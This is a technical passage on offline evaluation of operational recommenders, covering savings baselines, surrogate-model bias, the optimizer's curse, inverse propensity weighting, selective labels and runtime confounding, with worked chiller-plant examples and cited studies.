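Many organizations never saved their old forecasts or first releases, so the archives needed for a replay may not exist. A substitute can differ from what operators had, as RealBench showed by comparing reanalysis with operational weather data. An evaluator can leave out a missing field or start saving it now. The *KONTOGRAPH* system, for example, logs the model version and a fingerprint of its inputs when it makes each decision, so nobody has to reconstruct them later.

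Even a complete archive may have contained little of use at the time of a decision. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (2026) examines a method that looks up similar earlier states of a power grid to judge whether the grid would stay stable after a fault. With the most detailed description of the network's layout, only 2.55% of the recorded states had an earlier match. A coarse description raised this to 99.98%, but only by putting all the states in one group. A test that splits the records at random would hide the problem, because it could match a state with a later one. The operator must also simulate faults on a state before adding it to the archive, but the records are hourly, so this delay matters only if it exceeds an hour.

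Evaluators sometimes have to guess when information became available. The student data in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* do not show when teachers released grades, so the study assumes that students and staff could see a grade as soon as the student submitted the work. If this is wrong, some results meant to use only what was known at the time include grades that had not yet been released. A careful evaluator would run the replay with both an early and a late release time and report both scores. Wang and colleagues used the later time when the evidence was ambiguous.

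A replay's most serious limit is that it cannot show what untried advice would have caused. Xu and colleagues could calculate how a different order would have changed a shop's inventory, but they held customer demand at its recorded values. In a plant, a different setting on Monday would have changed Tuesday's readings, and the archive contains only the readings that followed the setting the operator chose. The nitrogen trials largely avoid this problem because researchers grew crops under the competing treatments side by side.

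Incomplete records can even lead to the wrong ranking of methods. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) trained 97 versions of film recommenders on ratings from before a fixed date and tested them on later ratings. They then ranked the same versions by the judgments of 51 users who had assessed a much fuller selection of films.

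The two rankings agreed only weakly. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was at most 0.43, so the rankings put at most about 72% of pairs in the same order. The version that ranked first on the fuller judgments ranked only 40th in the offline test that agreed with them most closely. The fuller judgments come from few people and record their interest in films rather than what they later watched. But ordinary rating logs mostly cover films that people had already chosen to see, and splitting the logs by date does not add the missing ratings for other films.

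## Baselines for what would have happened without the recommendation

A plant can meter how much energy it uses with a recommender in operation, but not how much it would have used without one. EVO's *IPMVP Core Concepts* is the central document of the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol, which companies use to agree on how much an energy project has saved. Under the protocol, someone estimates the baseline and subtracts the metered use:

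estimated saving = estimated baseline − metered use = true saving + (estimated baseline − true baseline).

The estimated saving is the baseline minus actual use, so any error in the baseline produces an equally large error in the saving. Because the saving is usually much smaller than the baseline, a small percentage error in the baseline can be a large percentage error in the saving. Suppose a plant used 1,000 MWh with the recommender and the evaluator estimates that it would otherwise have used 1,050 MWh, a saving of 50 MWh. An error of 10 MWh would be about 1% of the baseline but 20% of the estimated saving.

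| Error in the estimated baseline of 1,050 MWh | True baseline | True saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2% too low | 1,071 | 71 |
| None | 1,050 | 50 |
| 2% too high | 1,029 | 29 |
| 5% too high | 1,000 | 0 |

In an offline evaluation, the estimate is on the other side of the subtraction, because the recorded cost is that of present practice.

### Four baselines for the same recommender

The recommender in the chiller example follows the morning forecast and costs 83.6 a day on average. This is 16.4 less than the 100 a day it costs to always start the second chiller, but few operators follow such a fixed rule blindly.

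Suppose that the operators, using only their own judgment, start the chiller on 80% of hot days and leave it off on 60% of mild ones. Their average cost is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120 on hot days and 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 100 = 76 on mild days. Hot days make up 30% of the total, so the average across all days is 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 76 = 89.2. The recommender saves only 5.6 compared with this, because the operators were already saving the other 10.8 without it.

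| Baseline | Average daily cost | Gain of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule (always start) | 100 | 16.4 |
| Present practice | 89.2 | 5.6 |
| Statistical prediction of present practice, 2% too high | 91.0 | 7.4 |
| Hindsight reference | 72 | −11.6 |

If the vendor charges 10 a day, the plant would gain a net 6.4 a day according to the first row and lose 4.4 according to the second. The fixed rule is a fair baseline only for a plant that follows it. No recommender can beat the hindsight reference, so a comparison with that reference cannot show whether this one is worth buying.

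Before the plant adopts the recommender, its accounts show what the operators' decisions cost. Afterwards, the evaluator has to predict what those decisions would have cost. The simplest prediction is last summer's cost, which averaged 93.6 a day if 40% of the days were hot. The recommender would then appear to save 10 a day, almost twice the true figure, because this summer had fewer hot days. The evaluator can correct this by applying the operators' average costs of 120 on hot days and 76 on mild days to this summer's mix, which again gives 89.2 a day.

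### Predicting the old regime

Real evaluations use the same idea with more detailed models. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for hotels. One part learns to control the valves that let chilled water into the air-conditioning units. A separate part predicts how much energy the hotel would have used under its ordinary controls.

The first step is to fit a model on days without the new controller. ASHRAE, the US-based society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes a guideline for measuring savings called Guideline 14. In an outline of its current edition, ASHRAE (2023) lists recommended models, including this one for a building with heating and cooling on the same meter:

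E = C + B₁ · max(B₃ − T, 0) + B₂ · max(T − B₄, 0).

E is the energy use and T is the outdoor temperature. The building always uses C, plus more for heating when T is below B₃ and more for cooling when T is above B₄. Ali and colleagues fitted a cooling version to daily data from a 545-room hotel and found that cooling demand began at an average temperature of 20.25 °C. They also included other weather variables, such as the dew point. Of the 295 models they tried, this kind of regression tied for first and did about 23% better than the best model built from decision trees.

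A baseline model fitted partly on days with the new controller would treat the lower energy use as normal and underestimate the saving. The same thing happens if the model's inputs include something that the controller changes. For example, if the controller saves energy by letting rooms get a little warmer, a model that takes room temperature as an input will predict lower use on those days. Measured weather is a suitable input because the controller cannot affect it.

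EVO recommends that the baseline period cover a full operating cycle, from highest use to lowest, and come immediately before the change. If the period is older, the building may have changed in other ways since then.

The second step is to test the model on unseen days when the old controls were running. RMI (2017) distinguishes two kinds of error to look for. Bias is how far the model's total is too high or too low. Random error is how far it misses on individual days, usually measured by the CV(RMSE), the typical error divided by average use. Random errors partly cancel over many days, but bias doesn't. RMI advises that the bias over the training period should be zero or extremely small. An ordinary regression with a constant term meets this condition automatically, so meeting it is not evidence of low bias in later periods.

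Ali and colleagues required a CV(RMSE) of at most 15% and a bias of at most 5%. On a 43-day validation period, the CV(RMSE) was 14.1%, but the bias was 7.85%. They put the model into use despite the bias, which they attribute to a change at the hotel. The hotel used 26% more energy in December 2025 than a year earlier for the same peak heat and humidity.

On another held-out period of 46 days, the model's total was within 0.07% of the meter, partly by luck. The lowest daily error reported for such periods is 8.6%. With that error, even an unbiased model would typically miss a 46-day total by 8.6/√46, or about 1.3%, and by more if errors persist from day to day. On a third period, the total was off by 6.05%, enough to create the appearance of a saving as large as the one in the example above, or to hide it entirely. Retraining on a longer history of 607 days reduced this error to 1.38%. This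 improvement is more informative than the near-perfect match because it shows how much the result can depend on how recent the baseline data are.

In the last two steps, for each day with the new controller, the evaluator enters the weather into the model to predict use under the old controls, then subtracts the metered use from that prediction. EVO calls the weather correction a routine adjustment. If something else changed, such as the number of shifts or the size of the building, the evaluator has to estimate its effect separately, as a non-routine adjustment.

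The evaluator also needs to know how long to measure. Ali and colleagues use a formula from Guideline 14, which, without a factor close to 1, is

relative uncertainty of the saving ≈ 1.26 × t × CV(RMSE) × √(n / (n′ × m)) / F.

Here F is the saving as a share of the baseline, m is the number of days with the new controller, and t sets the confidence level (about 1 for 68% and 2 for 95%). The n days in the baseline period count as only n′ independent days, because a model that predicts too little one day will often do so the next. With the correlation of 0.70 that Ali and colleagues assume, a year of daily data counts as about 64 independent days.

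For a CV(RMSE) of 8.6%, they calculate that four weeks are enough to measure a 10% saving to within half its size at 68% confidence. That gives a range of 5% to 15%, with about a one-in-three chance that the true saving lies outside it. Measuring a 5% saving to the same relative precision takes about four months, and 95% confidence takes about four times as long in each case. The formula covers only random error, so a longer test does not correct a biased baseline.

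When only monthly bills are available, EVO's rule of thumb is that a saving must exceed about 10% of the baseline for analysts to confidently distinguish it from unexplained variation. More frequent readings and better models can make it possible to detect smaller savings.

The stated uncertainty can be wrong. *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (Gondian and Thiery, 2026) describes earlier tests on 537 commercial buildings chosen because they had not been renovated, so the true saving should have been zero. In one of these studies, even the best method's 95% interval contained the actual yearly energy use only 71% of the time. Another study found that most models predicted slightly too much energy use, which would make a useless recommender appear to save energy.

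Neither result is conclusive, because energy use in some of the buildings may really have changed between the two periods. Gondian and Thiery avoided this problem by simulating thousands of French homes, where they knew that nothing had changed. Their method accounts for errors that persist from day to day, and its intervals were about as reliable as they should be. Real buildings are less regular than simulated ones, so a method should at least pass this test, but passing doesn't prove that it works in practice.

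Ali and colleagues do not yet report any savings. Their controller has run since September 2026 on 104 air-conditioning units in a different hotel, where it logs its recommendations without carrying them out.

### Changes that have nothing to do with the controller

A model of the old regime describes the building as it was during the baseline period. Solonen, Häkkinen and colleagues, most of whom work at Danfoss, studied about ten years of data from apartment buildings with a Danfoss heating controller (*Evaluating consumption effects of intelligent control algorithms for district heated buildings*, 2026). In one building, heat use fell slightly after installation and then rose in the winter of 2022–23. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the controller had stopped working.

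Solonen and colleagues looked for another explanation in the sensor data. The relationship between water temperature and heating power had stayed the same, so the heating system had probably not changed. Rooms had become slightly cooler, which should have reduced heat use. But the air in the apartments had become drier when heat use rose, which suggests that someone had turned up the ventilation. Such a change calls for a non-routine adjustment, and EVO considers finding these changes the main difficulty of working from a whole-building meter.

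Slower changes are harder to notice. Solonen and colleagues cite an estimate that aging can worsen a building's energy performance by as much as 20% to 30% over 20 years, or somewhat more than 1% a year. After five years, a baseline from before the controller was installed would be too low by 5% or more, so a controller that still saved 5% would appear to save nothing.

Their remedy is to fit two models, one on roughly the last heating season before the controller started and one on the first season after. The effect of the controller is the difference between them for the same weather:

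effect = m_new(outdoor temperature, sunshine, indoor temperature) − m_old(outdoor temperature, sunshine).

The old model does not use indoor temperature as an input because few buildings measured it before the installation. Later changes to ventilation or insulation cannot distort the estimate because they do not affect either model. But the method assumes that the controller was the only major change in those two seasons and that its effect follows the same pattern in later years. If a building has changed a lot since then, the result is an estimate of what the controller would save in the building as it used to be.

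The evaluator also has to decide which changes were unrelated to the controller. If staff had turned up the ventilation because the new controller made the apartments stuffy, the extra heat use would be an effect of the controller and should count against it. A vendor has an interest in the answer, so someone else should decide.

When the old controls followed a known rule, one can also calculate what the rule would have done. Many of these buildings used a heating curve, which sets the temperature of the water in the radiators from the outdoor temperature alone. Solonen and colleagues estimate the relative change in space heating as

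effect = (actual water temperature − temperature under the old curve) / (temperature under the old curve − indoor temperature).

If the new controller supplied water at 48 °C when the old curve would have set it to 50 °C, and the rooms were at 21 °C, the effect would be −2/29, a saving of about 7%. This calculation requires no energy meter. But the radiator thermostats may already have been limiting the heat, in which case cooler water saves less than calculated. Solonen and colleagues recommend the method only as a last resort.

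### Savings that the neighbors pay for

A baseline can also be wrong because it covers too small an area. Researchers often test a new controller in a few rooms and report the energy saved there. In winter, a controller may save energy by letting a room cool down, but heat then flows in from the rooms next door, whose heaters work harder. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) calculated the size of this effect.

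Suppose that the controlled room is x degrees cooler than it would have been. Let α₁₀ be the heat that flows between the room and the outdoors for each degree of difference, and α₁₂ the heat that flows between the room and its neighbors. At a constant temperature and energy price,

- the room's own heater supplies (α₁₀ + α₁₂) · x less heat
- the neighbors' heaters supply α₁₂ · x more
- the building as a whole saves α₁₀ · x.

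Reporting only the controlled room's saving overstates the true saving by α₁₂ · x, which is α₁₂/α₁₀ times the true saving. For a room with no outside wall, α₁₀ is zero and none of the reported saving is real, because the surrounding rooms supply all the heat that the room's own heater doesn't.

Khabbazi and Kircher illustrate this with a simulated building in Indiana during five cold days in December 2022. The new controller heats a quarter of the floor area, and the old controls keep the rest at a constant temperature.

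| Heating cost over five days | Controlled zone | Rest of the building | Whole building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old controls everywhere | $10.17 | $30.49 | $40.66 |
| New controller in one zone | $8.34 | $31.70 | $40.04 |
| Saving | $1.83 | −$1.21 | $0.62 |

The apparent saving is $1.83, or 18% of the zone's heating cost, but the true saving is $0.62, or 6%. The apparent saving overstates the true saving by 195%, close to the 200% expected from the simple ratio for this building.

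An earlier review by Khabbazi, Kircher and others covered 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the controller ran only part of a building, and none of these papers explicitly corrected for heat from adjacent zones. Reported savings were substantially higher in the partial tests than in the whole-building ones. Khabbazi and Kircher attribute this largely to heat transfer, which fits the theory, but the two kinds of test could differ in other ways. For example, researchers who control only a few rooms may pick the most wasteful ones.

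The error is smaller when the controller saves money by heating at cheaper times. In a follow-up, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates*, simulated a whole winter in a two-story house with the new controller on the ground floor. With a heat pump and electricity prices that varied over the day, the ground floor appeared to save $103 and the house saved $62, an overstatement of 65%. With electric resistance heating and a flat price, the figures were $230 and $79, an overstatement of 190%. When prices vary, the controller can warm the floor in cheap hours and let it coast through expensive ones. This is a real saving that the upper floor does not pay for. If r is the saving from such shifting divided by the saving from lower temperatures, the relative overstatement is

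(α₁₂/α₁₀) / (1 + r).

EVO's protocol has long covered this problem, which it calls interactive effects. It requires the evaluator to estimate the effects outside the measured area or to measure a larger area. But a small saving is easy to miss when the whole building is measured. In the five-day example, the true saving was 1.5% of the building's heating cost, far below the 10% minimum that EVO suggests for monthly bills.

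Khabbazi and Kircher propose a correction that calculates the true saving from the temperature reduction, the energy prices and the building's heat-flow properties. It requires the temperature the room would have had, which is easy to know if the old controls held it constant, but not an estimate of how much energy the building would have used. The heat-flow properties are harder to determine, and nobody has yet tested the correction in a real building. It is necessarily exact in the simulations, because the same equations produce both the costs and the correction.

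### Replaying what the managers did

When a developer tests a recommender in a simulator, the simulator has to run present practice too. The easiest way is to replay the decisions that people made on the same day. This is unfair to those people, because they were responding to conditions in the real plant, and the simulator soon departs from those conditions.

*Learning to Staff* (Kujanpää, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of decision at Amazon, where warehouse managers move workers between the stages of a sorting system. Suppose a manager moved two people at 10:15 because packages were piling up in front of one stage. In the simulator, the pile may not form until 10:40. A replay of the manager's decisions still moves the two people at 10:15, when they have nothing to do there, and sends nobody at 10:40. The model under test receives the simulator's current state at each step,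 so it can send help when the pile forms. The managers may also have reacted to something the simulator leaves out.

Kujanpää and colleagues trained models on the records of 31,366 shifts and tested them on other shifts in two learned simulators. Their best model processed 2.4% more packages than the managers' replayed decisions did. This gain is small compared with the simulators' errors, since one simulator missed actual throughput by an average of 15.8%. They explain the problem with the replay and state that the result does not imply that the model would outperform humans in reality.

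Another of their results suggests how large the handicap may be. A model trained only to imitate the managers' decisions, good and bad alike, still beat the replayed managers by 1.6%. If imitation roughly reproduces the managers' own skill, most of the 2.4% comes from responding to the simulator, and only about 0.8 percentage points from better decisions. This estimate is rough because an imitation of many managers may leave out some of their individual mistakes, and because the software moved a worker only when the model's output was at least 90% in favor of the move, which avoids some costly reshuffling. Even so, an imitation model represents current practice more fairly than a fixed list of past decisions, and developers of such systems often train one anyway.

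The same study shows that the choice of baseline can change whether a result counts as a gain. A language model recommended staff moves in a third, hand-written simulator. With the best prompts, its recommendations produced throughput 2.0% below that of the managers' replayed decisions, even though the replay put the managers at a disadvantage. A fixed rule of never moving anyone was 4.6% below the replay, so the language model beat that rule by about 2.7%. A smaller language model, fine-tuned on past decisions and on the simulator's own assessments, came out 0.6% ahead of the replay, but the managers' disadvantage alone could explain that lead.

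### Baselines that participants can influence

A baseline can also be wrong because people whose payment depends on it have deliberately changed it. Grid operators run demand-response programs, which pay customers to use less electricity when supplies are short. The payment depends on the difference between a baseline and the metered use. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (2020) notes that customers may use more electricity beforehand to raise their baseline.

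*Eliciting Private User Information for Residential Demand Response* (2017) divides the measured reduction into two parts:

measured reduction = (baseline − what the customer would have used) + real reduction.

A common baseline is the customer's average use at the same hour on ten recent weekdays. The paper treats this average as correct in the long run, provided that customers don't manipulate it, but it can be far off on any given day. If a program pays for apparent reductions and does not charge for apparent increases, these random errors don't cancel out, and the program will pay some customers who haven't changed their use.

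California's grid operator adjusts its ten-day average for conditions on the day of the event. It multiplies the average by the ratio of the customer's use shortly before the event to its usual use at that time, changing the average by at most 20% in either direction. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (2017) shows that this gives customers a reason to use 20% more just before an event. Suppose a factory normally uses 100 kWh during the event hours and cuts this to 90 kWh. If it used 20% more than usual just before the event, its baseline is 120 kWh, and it is paid for a reduction of 30 kWh instead of 10 kWh. The paper proposes letting customers report their own baselines under payment rules that make exaggeration unprofitable.

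Two paper mills in New England, Lincoln and Rumford, used a more elaborate method. Akin Gump's *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation* (2013) reports that the US energy regulator FERC found they had inflated their baselines in 2007 and 2008 by running their own generators less than was economical, so that they drew more power from the grid. FERC describes how Rumford then returned to its routine use of the generator, which looked like a reduction on the meter. FERC alleged that Lincoln then offered reductions at the lowest permitted price to freeze its inflated baseline, so that later, normal days would not lower it.

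A baseball stadium in Baltimore came under suspicion while its owner was in a program that paid participants to reduce electricity use during grid emergencies. Troutman Energy Report recounts that witnesses saw the stadium lights go on when there was no game, immediately after the grid operator, PJM, had declared an emergency. FERC opened an investigation after PJM reported irregular consumption before three such events in 2010. If lights are on when an event begins, turning them off can produce a reduction.

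A baseline that ignores a customer's recent use is harder to manipulate, but it can be inaccurate. PJM used to credit households that lacked detailed meters with fixed savings estimates based on historical data. According to FERC (2026), PJM replaced these estimates with current measurements from a representative sample of households because the sample was more accurate.

Contracts for recommenders can create similar incentives. Under an energy performance contract (EVO's term), the vendor's payment depends on the savings, so the vendor gains from a baseline period when the plant ran badly. Operators who expect a target based on their present performance also have a reason to hold back. The plant can limit this by choosing a baseline period from before anyone proposed the contract, and by fixing the baseline model and the rules for adjustments before the recommender starts. Ali and colleagues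 also keep their baseline separate from the controller, use none of the controller's signals in it, and store each day's saving with the version of the model that produced it.

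## Scoring recommendations that nobody carried out

A point-in-time replay shows what a recommender would have advised, but not the outcome of advice that differs from what the operators did. Evaluators either predict that outcome with a model fitted to past data or look for records in which operators happened to do what the recommender advises. Both approaches can produce badly wrong estimates, even if the recommender had only the information available at decision time.

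### Predicting the outcome with a surrogate model

A surrogate model predicts the outcome of an action under given conditions. For each past decision, the evaluator enters the recorded conditions and the recommended settings, then treats the prediction as the result.

Jadhav and Liu did this with the cooling records of the Frontier supercomputer. For each ten-minute interval, their software tried a grid of slightly warmer supply temperatures and slightly lower flows, discarded those that broke a safety limit, and kept the one with the largest saving. They defined the saving as

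saving = max(measured power − predicted power with the new settings, 0).

This formula subtracts a prediction from a measurement, so the result includes the model's error. Suppose the plant drew 0.75 MW, and the model predicts 0.72 MW for the settings the plant used. Advice to change nothing would receive credit for saving 0.03 MW. If the prediction is too high instead, the formula gives zero, so the errors do not cancel out over the year.

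Jadhav and Liu added up all the power above the model's prediction and estimated that the plant wasted 85.2 MWh in the year. The model's average error was 0.0193 MW on the 80% of intervals used to fit it and 0.0259 MW on the rest. If it overpredicts as often and by as much as it underpredicts, half of this error counts as waste. Over the roughly 8,300 hours in the data, that comes to about 86 MWh, nearly the same as their estimate. Some of that 86 MWh may be real waste, but the model's inputs do not include outdoor weather, so extra fan power on a hot afternoon could also be counted as waste.

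In the reported saving of 82.1 MWh, each interval counts for no more than this apparent waste. By the same rule, a policy of changing nothing would have scored up to 85.2 MWh. Jadhav and Liu argue that model error cannot explain the result because even a systematic error would amount to only about 13 MWh a year, but a systematic error of 0.026 MW over 8,300 hours would amount to about 216 MWh.

A better formula would compare two predictions from the same model, one for the recorded settings and one for the new ones, so that unchanged settings would show zero saving. The calculation also unrealistically keeps the returning water at its recorded temperature even when the supply water is warmer or flows more slowly. The plant then appears to remove less heat, although the computers produce as much as before. One of the safety limits restricts this drop, but some of the predicted saving may still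 come from it.

### Advice without consequences

Wu, Cao and Cao (2025), in *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes*, tested a controller for a rotating drum that warms and moistens tobacco leaves in a cigarette factory. Live tests were often infeasible, so they used what they call advisor mode. At each step of a recorded batch:

1. The software reads the recorded temperatures and moisture.
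2. The controller recommends settings, such as the water flow.
3. The controller's own model predicts the next temperatures and moisture under those settings.
4. The replay moves on to the next recorded values, which resulted from the operators' settings.

The replay returns to the recorded values after each step, so the controller's advice never has lasting consequences. If the controller adds too much water, the next step still starts from the moisture that the operators achieved. The factory recorded data every second, but the tobacco takes five to eight minutes to pass through the drum, so most of the effect of a change in water flow would appear long after the replay had reset.

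Wu and colleagues compared the recorded and predicted values in 16 batches using the process capability index, a standard measure of how reliably a process stays within its limits:

index = min(upper limit − mean, mean − lower limit) / (3 × standard deviation).

The predicted values scored better on all three quality measures, but they leave out the random variation that the recorded values include. Suppose the limits are 1 unit either side of the mean and the recorded values have a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives an index of 0.67. If the predictable part of the variation has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the random part 0.4 (0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5²), predictions for the operators' own settings would have an index of 1.11, two thirds higher with no change in control. Wu and colleagues could have avoided this problem by using the same model to predict the outcomes of the operators' settings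 and comparing the two sets of predictions.

The test also kept each recommendation close to the setting the operators chose at that moment, generally within 10%. In live operation, the controller would have to make its recommendation before the operators chose. Wu and colleagues simplified only the test this way; their full design uses settings from similar past situations instead.

A simulator can calculate the later consequences of a decision. *Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) describes software that replays a recorded run up to a chosen point and then continues with a different decision. In one example, a factory assembles four monitors a period later than in the original run. The shipment is late, the factory pays a penalty of 8, and the customer's payment arrives after the simulation ends. A replay that returned to the recorded state after the change would have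 shown the monitors finished on time. The simulator can trace these effects exactly because its developers wrote the rules of the factory. A surrogate fitted to a real plant's records has to predict each step from its own earlier predictions, so its errors can build up.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if a surrogate's errors average zero for every action, its predictions for the actions a recommender picks can be too optimistic on average. The recommender picks the action with the best prediction, and a prediction is more likely to be the best if its error is favorable. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

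Suppose ten settings would all earn the same profit, and a model estimates each profit with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 2. On average, the highest of the ten estimates is about 3.1 above the true profit. The gap is about 1.1 with two settings and about 5.0 with 100. Searching more settings therefore makes the reported result look better even if none of them is an improvement.

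The curse doesn't depend on the options being equally good. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the option that is truly best. If the estimates are right on average, then

average of the highest estimate ≥ true value of the best option ≥ average true value of the chosen option.

The gap is small when the options differ by much more than the errors do. It is also smaller when the errors are similar across options, as they probably are for neighboring temperatures in the cooling study's grid. But that study's most cautious estimate, 13.4 MWh, counts only the 3.6% of intervals that passed several filters, one of which required a minimum saving. The median saving in these intervals was 0.035 MW, close to the model's typical error of 0.039 MW, so requiring a minimum saving probably favored intervals where the error made the saving look larger.

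Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, measured the curse in a simulation. They generated data in which a company sends each user one of several messages, and the same message is best for everyone. Choosing messages individually therefore could not beat sending everyone the best one. When the model that chose the messages also scored them, the estimated gain reached 32% with 20 messages. An estimate that also used the recorded outcomes showed a small loss.

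One remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the average of all the options:

adjusted estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m).

Here m is the average value of the options, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. If the options are all equally good, τ is zero and every estimate shrinks to the average, which is correct. Shrinkage can also change which option looks best. Suppose m is 10 and τ is 1. An option with an estimate of 14 and a σ of 2 shrinks to 10.8, while one with an estimate of 13 and a σ of 0.5 shrinks only to 12.4. The evaluator needs reasonable estimates of τ and σ from a source other than the winning estimate.

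Another remedy is to fit two models to separate parts of the data, choose the action with one and score it with the other. The second model's errors had no influence on the choice, so they don't favor the chosen action. This does not help with errors that both models share, such as those that arise because both models of the cooling plant omit the outdoor weather. Selection also inflates the score again if the evaluator scores twenty recommenders with the second model and reports only the best.

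### Learning from operators who did the same thing

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new decision rule would perform, using records made under an old one. It relies on the cases where the old rule led to the action the new one recommends.

Suppose the operators of the invented chiller plant decide mostly by whether the morning feels warm, which they note in the shift log. As before, they start the second chiller on 80% of hot days and leave it off on 60% of mild ones. Over 4,000 mornings, their records might look like this:

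| Morning | Mornings | Chance that operators leave the chiller off | Mornings with the chiller off | Average cost with it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels warm | 2,100 | 10% | 210 | 130 |
| Feels cool | 1,900 | 90% | 1,710 | 71.05 |

The average cost on the 1,920 mornings with the chiller off is 77.5, compared with 100 for starting it. A surrogate fitted to these mornings without the note about warmth would therefore recommend leaving the chiller off every day, which would cost 102 a day on average. Leaving it off looks cheaper in the records because the operators mostly did so when it was a good idea.

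Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this. The propensity is the probability that the old rule took the action, given the conditions. The evaluator keeps the records in which the operators did what the new rule advises and divides each cost by the propensity of the action taken. Each of the 210 warm mornings then counts ten times and each of the 1,710 cool ones counts 1.11 times, so together they represent all 2,100 warm and 1,900 cool mornings. The estimate is (2,100 × 130 + 1,900 × 71.05) / 4,000 = 102, which is correct.

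The doubly robust estimator combines this weighting with a surrogate. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, give the score for one record as

score = m(X, π(X)) + [1{A = π(X)} / e(π(X) | X)] × [Y − m(X, A)].

X stands for the recorded conditions, A for the action taken and Y for its outcome. π(X) is the action the new rule advises, m is the surrogate's prediction and e is the propensity. The term 1{A = π(X)} equals 1 if the action taken matches the advice and 0 otherwise. The score starts from the surrogate's prediction and, when the two actions match, adds the weighted error of that prediction. The evaluator averages the scores over all records.

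The estimate is right on average if either the surrogate or the propensities are correct. Suppose the surrogate predicts 77.5 for every morning with the chiller off. The weighted errors average 24.5, which brings the estimate back to 102. If both the surrogate and the propensities are wrong, the estimate can be wrong on average.

### When too few records match

Weighting only works if the old rule had some chance of taking each action that the new one advises, a condition called overlap. If the operators had never left the chiller off on a warm morning, the records would not show that doing so costs 130, and weighting could not recover that figure. Many plants run on fixed rules that always take the same action in the same conditions, so an evaluator has only the surrogate's estimate for any other action.

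Low propensities are a milder form of this problem. If the new rule always takes an action that the old one took with probability 0.05, only about 50 of 1,000 records match, and each has a weight of 20. A common measure of how much information the weighted records w carry is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw² = (50 × 20)² / (50 × 20²) = 50.

In the chiller example, the 1,920 matching mornings are equivalent to only about 690 equally weighted ones, because the 210 warm mornings carry more than half the weight. Evaluators often cap large weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it towards cases where the old rule usually agreed with the new one.

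A surrogate can give a much narrower interval than a weighted estimate and still be wrong, because the width reflects how much the model's predictions vary, not how accurate they are. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 10,000 records from a fashion retailer that recommended items from a range of about 80. The true click rate under the rule they were evaluating was 0.420%. The surrogate gave a 95% interval of 0.438% to 0.474%, which excludes the true rate. The intervals from the weighting methods included it but were about twenty times as wide, too wide to detect any plausible improvement.

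The problem is much worse when decisions come in sequence. If two rules agree 90% of the time at each step, they agree throughout only about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰) of 40-step runs. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a firm that offers discounts to 40 customers in a row, where each discount leads later customers to expect more. The task was to pick the best of six pricing rules using records of 500 runs. When the recorded discounts were random, the effective sample size for the best rule was about 1.5 runs.

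A surrogate for long-run profit did no better on these records. The rule it picked earned 0.21 less than the best one on average, while a rule picked at random from the six would have earned about 0.20 less. The best rule was to offer no discounts, which lowers customers' expectations. Random discounts seldom produced expectations that low, so the surrogate had to extrapolate. With records from seven pricing rules, the loss fell to 0.04. A plant that has changed its operating rules several times may have more useful records than one that made small random changes around a single rule.

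### Outcomes that exist only for some cases

Sometimes past decisions determine whether an outcome exists, which is called the selective labels problem. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) gives the example of lending, where a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it approved their loans.

Suppose 20% of applicants with a certain income would default. Loan officers meet the applicants in person and approve 80% of those who would repay and 40% of those who would default. The bank then lends to 72% of the applicants, 64% who repay and 8% who default, so the default rate in its records is 8/72, or 11%. A model trained on those records with income as its only input would predict 11%. If the bank then approved everyone with this income, 20% would default.

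If the officers' impressions are not on record, no weighting can correct this, but the evaluator can still work out a range for the true default rate. The bank rejected 28% of the applicants, and anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted, so the rate is between 8% and 36%. Such a range is often too wide to decide anything, but it doesn't depend on assumptions about the rejected applicants. The same problem arises in a plant where operators send a sample to the laboratory only when something looks wrong. A recommender trained on the laboratory results has no outcomes for the batches that looked fine.

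### Correcting with data the recommender cannot use

In the chiller example, the evaluator could correct the estimate because the shift log recorded how warm each morning felt. If the operators enter this at the end of the shift, it is in the historical records but not in the recommender's inputs at 6:00. A developer who removes it from the training data for that reason gets the misleading cost of 77.5 again.

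Coston and colleagues call this situation runtime confounding. They write V for the data that the model will have when it runs and Z for the other data that influenced past decisions. Z may be missing at run time because it arrives too late, because the law forbids its use, or because the model has to be simple. The aim is to predict Yᵃ, the outcome if someone takes action a, from V alone:

ν(V) = E[Yᵃ | V].

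They make four assumptions:

- V and Z together include everything that influenced both the past decision and the outcome.
- V alone does not.
- The recorded outcome of a case that received action a is the outcome that a produces.
- Every kind of case had some chance of receiving a.

The usual method fits a model to the cases that received action a, using V as the input. With μ(V, Z) for the expected outcome of a given both kinds of data, its bias is

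Σ μ(V, z) × [P(z | V, a) − P(z | V)], summed over the possible values z of Z.

In the chiller example, warm mornings are 10.9% of the mornings with the chiller off but 52.5% of all mornings. The bias is (130 − 71.05) × (0.109 − 0.525) = −24.5, which is the difference between 77.5 and 102. Guessing Z from V at run time does not remove the bias, because the guess adds no information to V.

The solution is to use Z in training but not in the final model:

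1. Using only the records with action a, fit a model of the outcome with V and Z as inputs. This is μ(V, Z).
2. Apply μ to all the records, including those with other actions, and fit a second model that predicts the result from V alone.

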